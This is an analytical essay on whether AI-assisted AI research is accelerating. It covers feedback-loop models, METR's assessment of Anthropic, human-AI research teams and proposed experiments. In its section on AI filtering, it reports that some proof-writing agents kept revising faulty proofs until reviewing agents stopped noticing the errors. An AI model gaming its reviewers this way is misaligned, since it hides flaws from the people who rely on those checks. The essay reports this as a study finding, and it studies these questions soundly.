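These figures are all averages over more than a year, and the help researchers get from each new point has probably been increasing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A recent figure could therefore be above the threshold even if the average is low.

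They also derive x without surveys, by treating a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. Older estimates imply that one index point is equivalent to about 16% to 35% more computing power for running the model. How much this adds to research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems. If the share were 10%, x would be between 0.015 and 0.03, a tenth to a fifth of the threshold. Even on the more favourable estimate, the share would have to exceed half for x to pass the threshold. However, this method can't account for work that a better model can do but no number of weaker copies could, and forming a new abstraction might be that kind of work.

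### Growth spurts

A loop can also start above 1 and then fall below it, as in the growth spurts described earlier. Suppose AI systems improve only one of two necessary training processes, whose efficiencies are A1 and A2. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, the compute costs of the two processes add up, so the overall efficiency A follows from:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If both efficiencies start at 1 and AI systems raise A2 to 100, A only rises from 0.5 to 0.99, just short of its limit of 1.

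The loop weakens well before A gets near that limit. At the start, a 1% rise in A2 raises A by 0.5%, but once A2 has reached 10, it raises A by only 0.09%. Suppose the loop that improves A2 starts with a strength of 3. Its strength falls to the threshold of 1 when A2 reaches 5. Overall efficiency has then risen by only two-thirds, and from that point even progress on A2 slows down.

Acceleration could resume if AI systems also learned to improve A1, the neglected process, or if a new paradigm made it unnecessary. In AI research, though, the neglected process could easily be architecture design, because testing architectures takes so much compute. The spurt would then end for lack of new architectures, the kind of discovery that could restart it.

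### Progress on checkable tasks

The loop requires only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from broad ones, which determine how useful AI is in the rest of the economy. Speeding up a program is a typical narrow task, because a computer can check within minutes whether the new version is faster. Choosing a company's strategy is a broader task, and it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. If AI systems improve mainly at tasks with quick checks, algorithms could improve faster and faster while broader abilities lag behind.

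Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 15%, but adds 20% less to broad capability than the doubling before it. Broad progress then slows by 8% per doubling (1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92), even though algorithmic progress is accelerating. This could happen if ordinary scaling is enough to make AI systems better than people at optimisation, while other abilities lack suitable training data.

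A similar split could occur within AI research. Agents might become excellent at raising benchmark scores but remain poor at making major breakthroughs, such as developing a model that learns efficiently in an unfamiliar environment. The loop would then speed up work within existing paradigms but contribute little to finding new ones.

Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, but they describe how the gains could spread. An agent optimising a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while in use. That discovery would improve many broad abilities, including some needed for research.

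### Loops that run through revenue

The calculations so far hold compute fixed. In practice, better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the models further. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of connected feedback loops like this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, and Cunningham and colleagues build on it. In this theory, growth can be explosive even if no single loop reaches 1, as long as the loops are strong enough together.

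Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up work on algorithms by 0.6% and purchases of chips by 0.5%. Suppose also a 1% larger stock of chips speeds up chip purchases by 0.6% and work on algorithms by 0.5%. Neither loop would accelerate on its own. But if algorithms and chips both grow by 1%, the yearly additions to both grow by 1.1%, so the combined process accelerates. For more complicated cases, Davidson and his co-authors put these responses in a matrix and check whether its largest eigenvalue, which measures their combined strength, is above 1.

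An AI company's progress could therefore speed up even if its software loop had a strength of only 0.6. That would depend on chip factories and power stations, which take years to build, and Cunningham and colleagues expect these larger loops to be slower. They also note that companies fund most of their spending with investors' money. For now, this loop relies more on what investors expect AI to earn than on what it earns now.

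### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for acceleration inside a frontier company. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's list of the material it saw, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

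METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the company's version of the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic had made as much progress in a year as in the previous two years. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its team members disagreed with one another.

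METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but considered that estimate very uncertain. If the 80% applies to the extra 0.9, AI use alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. METR also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

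The help came mostly from AI systems assisting researchers. METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw early signs of such contributions.

The doubling was larger than many specialists had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. In an August 2025 forecasting study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a 20% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave it an 8% chance.

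METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data, and found no evidence of a significant one that would stop progress within twelve months. This is only weak evidence that a growth spurt won't end soon, because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

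The published rate also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Infobae reports METR's concern that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The choice of starting date also matters. In an earlier Anthropic analysis described by forecastingaifutures, the speed-up was 1.86-fold if the faster period began with Opus 4.5 but 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6, released only a few months later.

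Employees' estimates were far higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. A 12-fold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be real if research time is mostly spent waiting for experiments, but people may have answered the polls without much thought.

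### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI carries out. Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

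The index measures who leads the work, so it can rise without any change in the speed of research. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A doubling of speed therefore suggests that AI also sped up much of the work that people still led, which fits METR's finding about assistance.

After METR's study came out, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and promised a report with the company's own analysis in the coming weeks. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Anthropic based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from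 Lagging Indicators*). It did not consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold by itself. The filing is therefore partly a forecast and adds little independent support to METR's measurement.

METR was less sure that Anthropic had been below its thresholds earlier in the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

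### How a weak loop can double the pace

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. This estimate and METR's finding that progress has already doubled in speed can both be right, because they measure different things. METR compared today's pace with the past at a company whose resources were growing, while Naam estimated how strong the loop must be to produce an explosion.

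A loop below the threshold still multiplies the effect of outside inputs. If those inputs grow at a steady rate, a loop of strength s makes algorithms improve 1/(1 − s) times as fast in the long run as they would with no feedback. The pace doubles when s is 0.5 and triples when s is 0.67. In both cases, progress would gradually slow if the number of staff and chips stopped growing, so neither is a self-sustaining acceleration.

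Training compute can keep growing at its earlier rate even if faster growth is ruled out. On Cunningham and colleagues' values, growing compute contributed about 10 of the 17 points a year and better algorithms about 7. If compute still contributes 10 points and the total has risen 1.9-fold to 32, algorithms now contribute about 22, so they would have to be improving about three times as fast as before. That is a remarkable change, but a loop with a strength of 0.67 could sustain it.

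If the loop is as weak as Naam's estimate implies, between 0.1 and 0.2, it would raise the long-run pace by only 11% to 25%. Most of the measured speed-up would then need another cause, such as a one-time gain from adopting AI agents throughout the company. Suppose such a gain suddenly doubles research effort, with λ and r at 1, a loop of 0.2 and outside inputs that triple each year. Algorithms would at first improve twice as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast after a year and 1.3 times after two years, because the easier improvements run out and the one-time gain doesn't repeat.

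The two estimates are compatible, but they become harder to reconcile the longer the faster pace lasts. METR's data cover about a year, which is too short to show whether the speedup is a jump that is fading or a feedback loop that is getting stronger.

Anthropic has since added a small delay to the loop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 30 November saying that AI can't yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. If a new generation takes six months, the wait lengthens the cycle by about 8%. If it takes one month, the increase is almost half. A fixed wait also rules out a literal explosion, which would require the time between generations to shrink towards zero.

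### Whether a new paradigm contributed

The public evidence doesn't show whether any of the speed-up came from a new paradigm. McCandlish said Anthropic had decided not to share exactly what was driving the speed-up because the information was commercially sensitive and could serve others as a road map. METR's finding about autonomous contributions makes it unlikely that an AI system working alone had discovered something as important as the transformer, but researchers could have done so with AI's help.

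A new architecture could appear in the data as a single jump. According to forecastingaifutures, Anthropic's score rose by about 8 points between Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, a gain that had previously taken about six months. If the score rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, an 8-point rise takes about 3.4 times as much effective compute. A larger training run could have provided that increase without any new design.

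Later models make it less likely that a single jump explains the whole year's progress. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October. Infobae reports that adding newer models to the data raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. If Mythos Preview had been one lucky step and progress had then returned to its old rate, the estimate should have fallen.

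An architecture with a higher scaling exponent could explain a lasting change, because the same growth in compute would then bring more progress every year. To explain the whole speed-up, the architecture would have to make each increase in compute add about 2.5 times as many index points as before. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the exponent b was only about 1.4 times as high for modern transformers as for LSTMs. The comparison is rough because the index and the prediction error are different measures, but it suggests that a new architecture would have to be an even bigger advance than the transformer to explain the speed-up on its own. Many smaller improvements, made faster with AI's help, are a more likely explanation.

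## Why human-AI research teams might come first

METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krier expects new paradigms to come at first from researchers and AI agents working closely together. If he is right, such teams could find much better approaches before AI systems can do so alone. An escape from diminishing returns would then start sooner, but part of the process would still run at human speed.

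### What the claim says

The joint-discovery claim is that, for some period, teams of researchers and AI systems will make discoveries that neither would make alone in that time. The time limit matters because people with unlimited time could work through almost any search that an AI system can.

This claim goes further than saying that people supervise AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. A company might keep people in these roles for safety or legal reasons even if they contributed nothing to its discoveries.

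The claim of joint discovery is also stronger than the claim that AI saves researchers time. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less, such as building an interactive display of data that would once have taken too long to be worth doing. Self-reports like these tend to be too high, but even a true threefold speedup wouldn't establish joint discovery, because the researchers might just be reaching the same results sooner.

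### Centaurs and cyborgs

The idea that a person and a computer together can beat either one alone comes from chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a chess program. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov concluded that the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Players later called a person and program working together a "centaur".

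In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online chess tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Their opponents included grandmasters with computers. The amateurs were weaker players, but they were very good at deciding which positions their programs should examine more deeply. Kasparov thought their method of working with the machines mattered more than either chess skill or computing power.

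*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 management consultants and distinguishes "centaurs", who divide a task between themselves and AI, from "cyborgs", who work with AI on nearly every step. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access to it finished 12% more, worked 25% faster and produced better answers. On a task chosen to mislead the model, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. The experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone, so it can't show whether the consultants added anything to what the model could do.

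The same year, Nicholas Kees and a writer using the name Janus published *Cyborgism*, a post about AI safety research. They proposed that researchers use language models to extend their own thinking instead of handing work to autonomous agents. A researcher might have a model continue a text in many ways, pick the most interesting version, and have the model continue that one in many ways too. Krier's "cyborgian dynamic" is broader because it also includes autonomous agents.

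### How a team could find what neither would find alone

Agents can read thousands of papers, write code and run experiments day and night, while people can choose the problem, recognise when a surprising result matters and abandon an approach that isn't working. These abilities seem complementary, since agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues handled the engineering well but made poor choices once their first hypotheses failed.

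Suppose agents test 500 new architectures on small networks. One of them makes 10% more errors than a transformer, but the gap narrows slightly each time the network gets bigger. An agent that ranks the designs by their scores would discard it. A researcher who knows that a better design can do worse in small networks might ask for a larger test. If that test shows the design is the best of the 500, the team will have found it by combining the researcher's judgment with a search the researcher could not have done without the agents.

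A human-AI team could be much more likely to make a discovery than either partner alone if their strengths differ. Suppose a discovery needs two insights, and that in a given year a researcher has a 50% chance of finding the first but only a 2% chance of finding the second. For an AI system, the chances are reversed. Working alone, each has a 1% chance of finding both. If they share what they find, the team has a 51% chance of finding each insight and a 26% chance of finding both.

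If the researcher and the AI system worked separately and reported only finished discoveries, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be about 2%. Most of the team's advantage therefore comes from combining partial results. That advantage would disappear if both were good at finding the same insight and bad at finding the other.

### The speed limit that human work sets

Krier mentions taste, creativity and bureaucracy as examples of the 5% of work that could still limit the pace once AI has automated the rest.

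Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI systems can do 95 days of that work 100 times as fast. Their part then takes just under a day. People still need five days for the rest, so the whole project takes about six days, which is about 17 times as fast. Even if the AI systems finished their part instantly, the project would still take five days, so the speedup could never exceed 20 times.

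At that point, people's work takes up 84% of the time. Doubling the speed of the AI systems again would raise the overall speedup only from 17 to 18 times, while halving the time people need would raise it to 29 times. The company would gain far more by helping people decide faster, or by handing some of their decisions to AI, than by speeding up its agents. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, along with compute.

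The human part of the work can also grow, because faster agents produce more for people to judge. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI co-mathematician* that an AI system can draft a 20-page proof in minutes, while an expert may need days to check it. If a draft takes ten minutes to write and two eight-hour days to check, the system can write 96 drafts in the time the expert takes to check one.

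Teams therefore need AI systems to filter the work before people see it, but these filters can fail. Zheng and colleagues had AI agents review the proofs that other agents wrote. In fairly rare cases, an agent that couldn't repair a faulty proof kept revising it until the reviewers no longer noticed the error. These proofs were also hard for people to untangle.

### Experiments that compare teams with each partner alone

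Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the largest review of such combinations. On average, the combinations did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did clearly better than people alone, but that is a much easier standard to meet.

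The result depended on whether people or the AI system did better alone. When people did better, adding the system usually helped. In one study, people classified 81% of bird pictures correctly and an AI system 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the system did better, adding people usually made the result worse. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, the system was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system.

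Performance also depended on the type of task. Human-AI combinations did worse than the best partner alone on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list, but somewhat better on tasks that involved creating something. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and their average gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most used AI systems far weaker than today's. They also used short tasks that either the person or the AI system could attempt alone. They provide little direct evidence about research that takes months, but they show that pairing a person with an AI system doesn't automatically combine their strengths.

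A later trial found a similar problem with a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult medical cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it made little use of its diagnostic ability.

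A small part of Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study of research ideas relates more closely to the joint-discovery claim. They tested both the ideas their AI agent ranked highest and a set that one of the researchers picked by hand from the agent's output. Reviewers rated the hand-picked set somewhat higher overall. This suggests that human selection can improve a set of machine-generated ideas, although such early ratings predicted results poorly.

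### How often agents at OpenAI need help

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every day of human work. Until June, there had been fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. OpenAI also found that high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over six months involved at least one human intervention. This is good evidence that long tasks often succeed through some form of collaboration. It is weaker evidence for joint discovery, because an intervention could be anything from supplying a forgotten password to contributing a project's central idea, and the agents might have succeeded without it. Nearly half of the successes involved no human help.

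The sample excludes tasks whose outcome OpenAI couldn't determine. Open-ended research probably produces more such tasks than routine programming does, so the figures may be least informative about the work that could lead to a new paradigm.

### A gap that a mathematician could fill

The clearest case of joint discovery so far comes from mathematics. Google's AI co-mathematician is a workspace in which a coordinating agent assigns parts of a problem to other agents, and a mathematician can step in at any time. An early user, Marc Lackenby, gave it an open problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems in group theory.

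Mathematicians can describe a group by listing some basic elements, called generators, and rules they obey, called relations. For example, one generator *a* with the relation *a*² = 1 gives a group of two elements. Without the relation, the powers of *a* never repeat and the group is infinite. The problem is whether every finite group has a finite description like this one, in which removing any single relation makes the group infinite.

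The system set some agents to prove the statement and others to disprove it. One agent ran a computer search and found two descriptions without the required property. It correctly noted that this didn't disprove the statement, since the same groups might have other descriptions with that property. A reviewing agent then suggested a way to prove the statement, but the reviewers found a gap in the resulting proof.

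Lackenby read the rejected proof and thought its strategy was extremely clever. When he read the reviewer's objection, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. He explained the correction, and the system wrote out a complete proof. He then generalised the result and added examples. In a final review, the agents found two small mistakes for him to fix.

Both sides contributed something essential to this proof, as the joint-discovery claim predicts. But this doesn't show that neither could have proved the theorem alone. Lackenby might have found a proof with more time, and nobody reported letting the agents keep working on the gap without him. The system ran on Google's models from early 2026, and newer models might fill such a gap themselves. The case also concerns a single theorem, so it isn't evidence that a team can create a new paradigm.

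Another user, Semon Rezchikov, valued the system for quickly showing him that an approach wouldn't work. He said he might otherwise have spent a week on it. This benefit could be large in a search for new architectures, where most ideas fail, but it mainly saves time. Zheng and colleagues also report that some users found the system less useful, and that the models' judgement was "far behind" people's when unexpected difficulties arose.

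### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

It is often hard to tell who contributed what to a discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a biological discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". In viruses that infect bacteria, Claude had found reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, next to a long series of repeated DNA sequences. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

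The scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases and had them search genetic databases for interesting new ones. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They identified more than 200,000 of these enzymes, examined about 3,500 more closely and narrowed those down to 20. One agent then noticed the repeats. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, which showed that the viruses copy the repeats into short pieces of RNA.

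Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022, before Anthropic released Claude. He later used Claude to write code and edit manuscripts, and shared unpublished findings with it, including the link between the enzymes and the RNA. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

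NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* points out that no public evidence shows Mestre's findings reached the agents. According to the article, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have recognised the repeats as part of a larger system. Outside experts quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* called the work early and incremental. Nobody yet knows what the system does, or whether it could edit genes.

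If the agents worked independently, they found in a day what had taken a human team much longer, which would be evidence that AI systems can make discoveries with little help. If they somehow drew on Mestre's work, people had made the main discovery first. Either way, this is not a good example of a discovery that needed both humans and AI, although the laboratory work did depend on people.

The Irish Times also notes that Anthropic's scientists did not describe the exact prompts they used. Without the prompts and the agents' logs, outsiders can't tell how much the scientists guided the search. Any serious test of the joint-discovery claim would need these records, along with attempts at the same problem by people and AI systems working separately.

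### How long the joint phase might last

In chess, teams of people and programs outperformed programs alone for a long time, but they no longer do. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 tournament open to both, the teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. That was 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so people could still improve a program's play long after the best machine had overtaken the best human. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse. Correspondence players are still allowed to use programs, but most of their top-level games end in draws, which leaves people little opportunity to improve the results.

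The joint phase could be longer or shorter in AI research than it was in chess. Chess has fixed rules and every game produces a clear result, so programs could learn from millions of games. Research has no comparable supply of scored examples, which might keep human judgement useful for longer. But general AI systems are improving much faster than chess programs did.

The team's advantage in the two-insight calculation would shrink if the AI system improved while the researcher's chances stayed at 50% for the first insight and 2% for the second.

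| AI system's chance of each insight | AI system alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 50% | 1% | 26% |
| 50% and 50% | 25% | 38% |
| 95% and 95% | 90% | 93% |

The calculation always puts the team at least slightly ahead because it assumes that people never reject a good idea from the AI system. The doctors who made little use of GPT-4 show that this assumption can be wrong, in which case a team could do worse than the AI system alone.

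OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If it worked as intended, it would take over much of what people now contribute. A company's target is weak evidence that it will have the system on time, although OpenAI met its previous target, by its own measurements. Anthropic's tests of how well Claude chooses next steps are better evidence that AI judgement is improving, at least on small decisions.

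### Whether AI systems could get there alone first

AI systems might also reach new paradigms first because they don't have to wait for people. In the 100-day project, the team takes about six days. An AI system that did everything 100 times as fast would take one day, so it could make about six attempts while the team made one.

If the chances in the table apply to each attempt, an AI system with a 1% chance of success has about a 6% chance over six independent attempts, well below the team's 26%. When its chance per attempt rises to 25%, six attempts give it an 82% chance, which is higher than the team's 38% even though each of its attempts is still less likely to succeed than the team's.

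This argument assumes that a failed attempt uses few resources and that the system can tell when it has succeeded. Both assumptions are reasonable in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof. They also held in Anthropic's experiment on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, in which parallel agents did far better than two researchers. The agents had a score to work towards, so they didn't need people to judge each step. This experiment is the best evidence that AI systems can outperform people at research without close collaboration, though it didn't include a human-AI team.

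New architectures are a harder case. If each attempt needs a large training run, six attempts take six times as much experimental compute, and a company may have enough for only one. It would then do better to wait five days for a researcher to help choose which attempt to run. Copies of one model also tend to repeat each other's ideas, so six of their attempts may be worth much less than six independent ones. Mixed teams are therefore most likely to come first where experiments need a lot of compute and success is hard to recognise, as is usually the case in work on new paradigms.

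### Whether working with AI narrows people's ideas

The joint-discovery claim also assumes that people keep thinking of things that AI systems would not. A reader commenting on Krier's essay questions this, arguing that heavy use of language models wears away the habits of thought that lead people to new paradigms, so people and models could gradually become good at the same things. The reader gives no evidence for this effect, but a few studies have measured something similar.

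Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants who used GPT-4 produced better ideas that varied less from person to person. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found the same pattern in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative on average, but they were also more similar to one another. Both experiments measured what people produced while using AI, so they don't show that the effect lasts after people stop using it.

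In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues analysed 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. However, the AI-assisted papers together covered a range of topics about 5% smaller than the other papers did. The study can't show that AI changed how scientists think, because most of the AI-assisted research used older forms of AI, such as image classifiers, and scientists may simply have applied AI to fields that already had plenty of data.

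Even so, a loss of variety would hurt mixed teams in particular. If working with AI cut the researcher's chance of finding the first insight from 50% to 10%, the team's chance of making the discovery would fall from 26% to 6%. The AI system's chance of making it alone would still be 1%, so the team would keep an advantage, but a much smaller one. No study appears to have measured how long-term use of AI affects researchers' ability to come up with new paradigms. A study could have researchers write down their ideas before consulting an AI system, and track over several years how far those ideas differ from the system's own.

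## Observations that would support or undermine the argument

Each of the five premises, and the claim about human-AI research teams, has consequences that researchers could check, though no single experiment could settle whether AI systems can escape diminishing returns by finding new paradigms. Some tests need only public models and rented chips, while others need records that only an AI company has.

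| Claim | Supporting observation | Undermining observation | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Returns diminish more within a paradigm than across paradigms | The effort needed per doubling of efficiency climbs within each architecture and drops after a switch, even counting the search for the new one | Effort per doubling climbs just as fast when switches are included | Partly, since companies rarely publish their research effort |
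| 2. Much better approaches exist | A new design keeps or widens a large advantage over a well-tuned transformer as both get bigger | Broad searches of very different designs find only small, constant gains | Yes for published designs, up to medium scale |
| 3. AI systems can find them | Dated records show an AI system originating a design that others adopt and build on | AI systems keep supplying refinements while people originate the major designs | Mostly in open projects and public contests |
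| 4. The compute and data available are enough to test and adopt them | Small runs predict which designs win at full size, and extra researchers help even with fixed compute | Predictions fail at larger sizes, and extra researchers achieve little without extra compute | Predictions partly, staffing experiments only with a company's help |
| 5. Each discovery speeds up the next enough | Comparable discoveries take less and less time with outside inputs held fixed | Waits lengthen, or shorten only because companies add staff and chips | Release dates yes, inputs mostly no |
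| Human-AI research teams get there first | Joint teams beat both people alone and AI alone on the same open questions and budget | AI alone does as well or better | Yes with public models, no with unreleased ones |

In the second row, one successful design would establish premise 2, but no number of failed searches could rule out a better design that nobody has tried.

### Old and new architectures at several sizes

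Suppose a laboratory trains an old and a new architecture on the same text at four sizes, each using ten times as much compute as the last. At each size, it estimates how many times more compute the old architecture would need to match the new one. If the ratio is always 3, the gain is constant. If the ratios are 1.2, 1.9, 3.1 and 4.9, the new architecture's advantage grows with compute, and the same trend would give a ratio of about 32 in a run 10,000 times larger than the largest of the four. A laboratory that tested only the third size could hardly tell the two cases apart, because the ratio would be about 3 in both.

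The comparison is fair only if both designs get equal tuning at every size. Researchers should also repeat the runs with different starting weights and write down their prediction for the largest size before training at that size. A record of such predictions would test premise 4 too, because a company that can trust small runs needs fewer large ones.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed scaling experiments like this in 2025. They thought researchers had already learned most of what they could from existing data, and that experiments were the best way to make further progress. They also wanted experiments that separate better algorithms from better training text, as Patel and Han have since done with small models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledged the main limitation, which is that only someone who can pay for a frontier training run can check whether a gain holds at that scale.

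Testing Premise 1 also requires a record of research effort. Suppose three successive doublings of efficiency within one architecture take 10, 20 and 40 researcher-years. If finding a new architecture and getting the next doubling from it takes 15 researcher-years, switching has restored the earlier returns. If it takes 80, the switch has only continued the trend. The total has to include effort spent on failed alternatives, or new architectures will seem to take less work than they did.

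### Records of who proposed each change

Cunningham and colleagues say that one of the biggest unknowns is the share of technical advances that AI systems produce. A company could measure this share by recording every change it adopts in training its models. Each entry would state when the change was first proposed, who or what proposed it, the prompts that led to it, the gain in a controlled test, and any later work that built on it. The record should also include rejected proposals, to show whether AI systems propose better ideas or just more of them.

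Counting entries would be misleading. Suppose AI systems propose 95 of 100 adopted changes, each raising training efficiency by 0.1%, and people propose the other five, each raising it by 20%. The AI systems' changes would multiply efficiency by about 1.1, and the people's changes by about 2.5. AI would account for 95% of the changes but only about 9% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For premise 3, a single new design that other researchers build on would matter more than hundreds of adjusted settings.

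Many entries in the register won't have a single author. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) discusses this difficulty and proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI takes over AI research. It mentions a standard from the software company Cursor for labelling code that AI wrote. For major decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, it suggests asking staff whether the AI system generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the documents, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. The same questions would suit new architectures. Staff might understate AI's part to protect their reputations, so the register would be more reliable if the company compared their answers with the agents' logs.

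### Equal-budget trials

One of the 14 metrics directly tests the claim about human-AI research teams. Chan and colleagues want to compare people alone, AI systems alone and joint teams on the same research tasks. They would set rules in advance for how the teams work together, such as whether people can redirect the agents or take over part of a task.

A trial could give each of 30 open questions in AI research to three teams, with $50,000 per team. The money would cover wages, model use and experiments, so a team without people could spend more on chips. Reviewers would grade the results without knowing which kind of team produced them, and would check a year later whether anyone had used the results.

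A fourth group would make the trial more informative. In it, people and AI systems would each get half the budget and work separately, and the better of their two results would be the group's score. This group would include both kinds of researcher, as the joint teams do, so if the joint teams beat it too, their advantage would come from combining partial ideas.

Thirty questions might still be too few. Suppose joint teams succeed on 12 and AI systems alone on 6. If every attempt had a 30% probability of success, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. With 100 questions and scores of 40 and 20, it would do so about one time in 400.

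The choice of questions also affects the result. Chan and colleagues expect joint teams to do better on long, ambiguous projects, and AI alone to do better on well-defined work that agents can divide among themselves. Participants' skill matters too, so repeating the trial a year later with different people would make the two results hard to compare. Companies might be reluctant to publish either outcome, because a win for joint teams could undermine their marketing of AI agents and a win for AI alone could alarm the public.

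### Random assignment inside a laboratory

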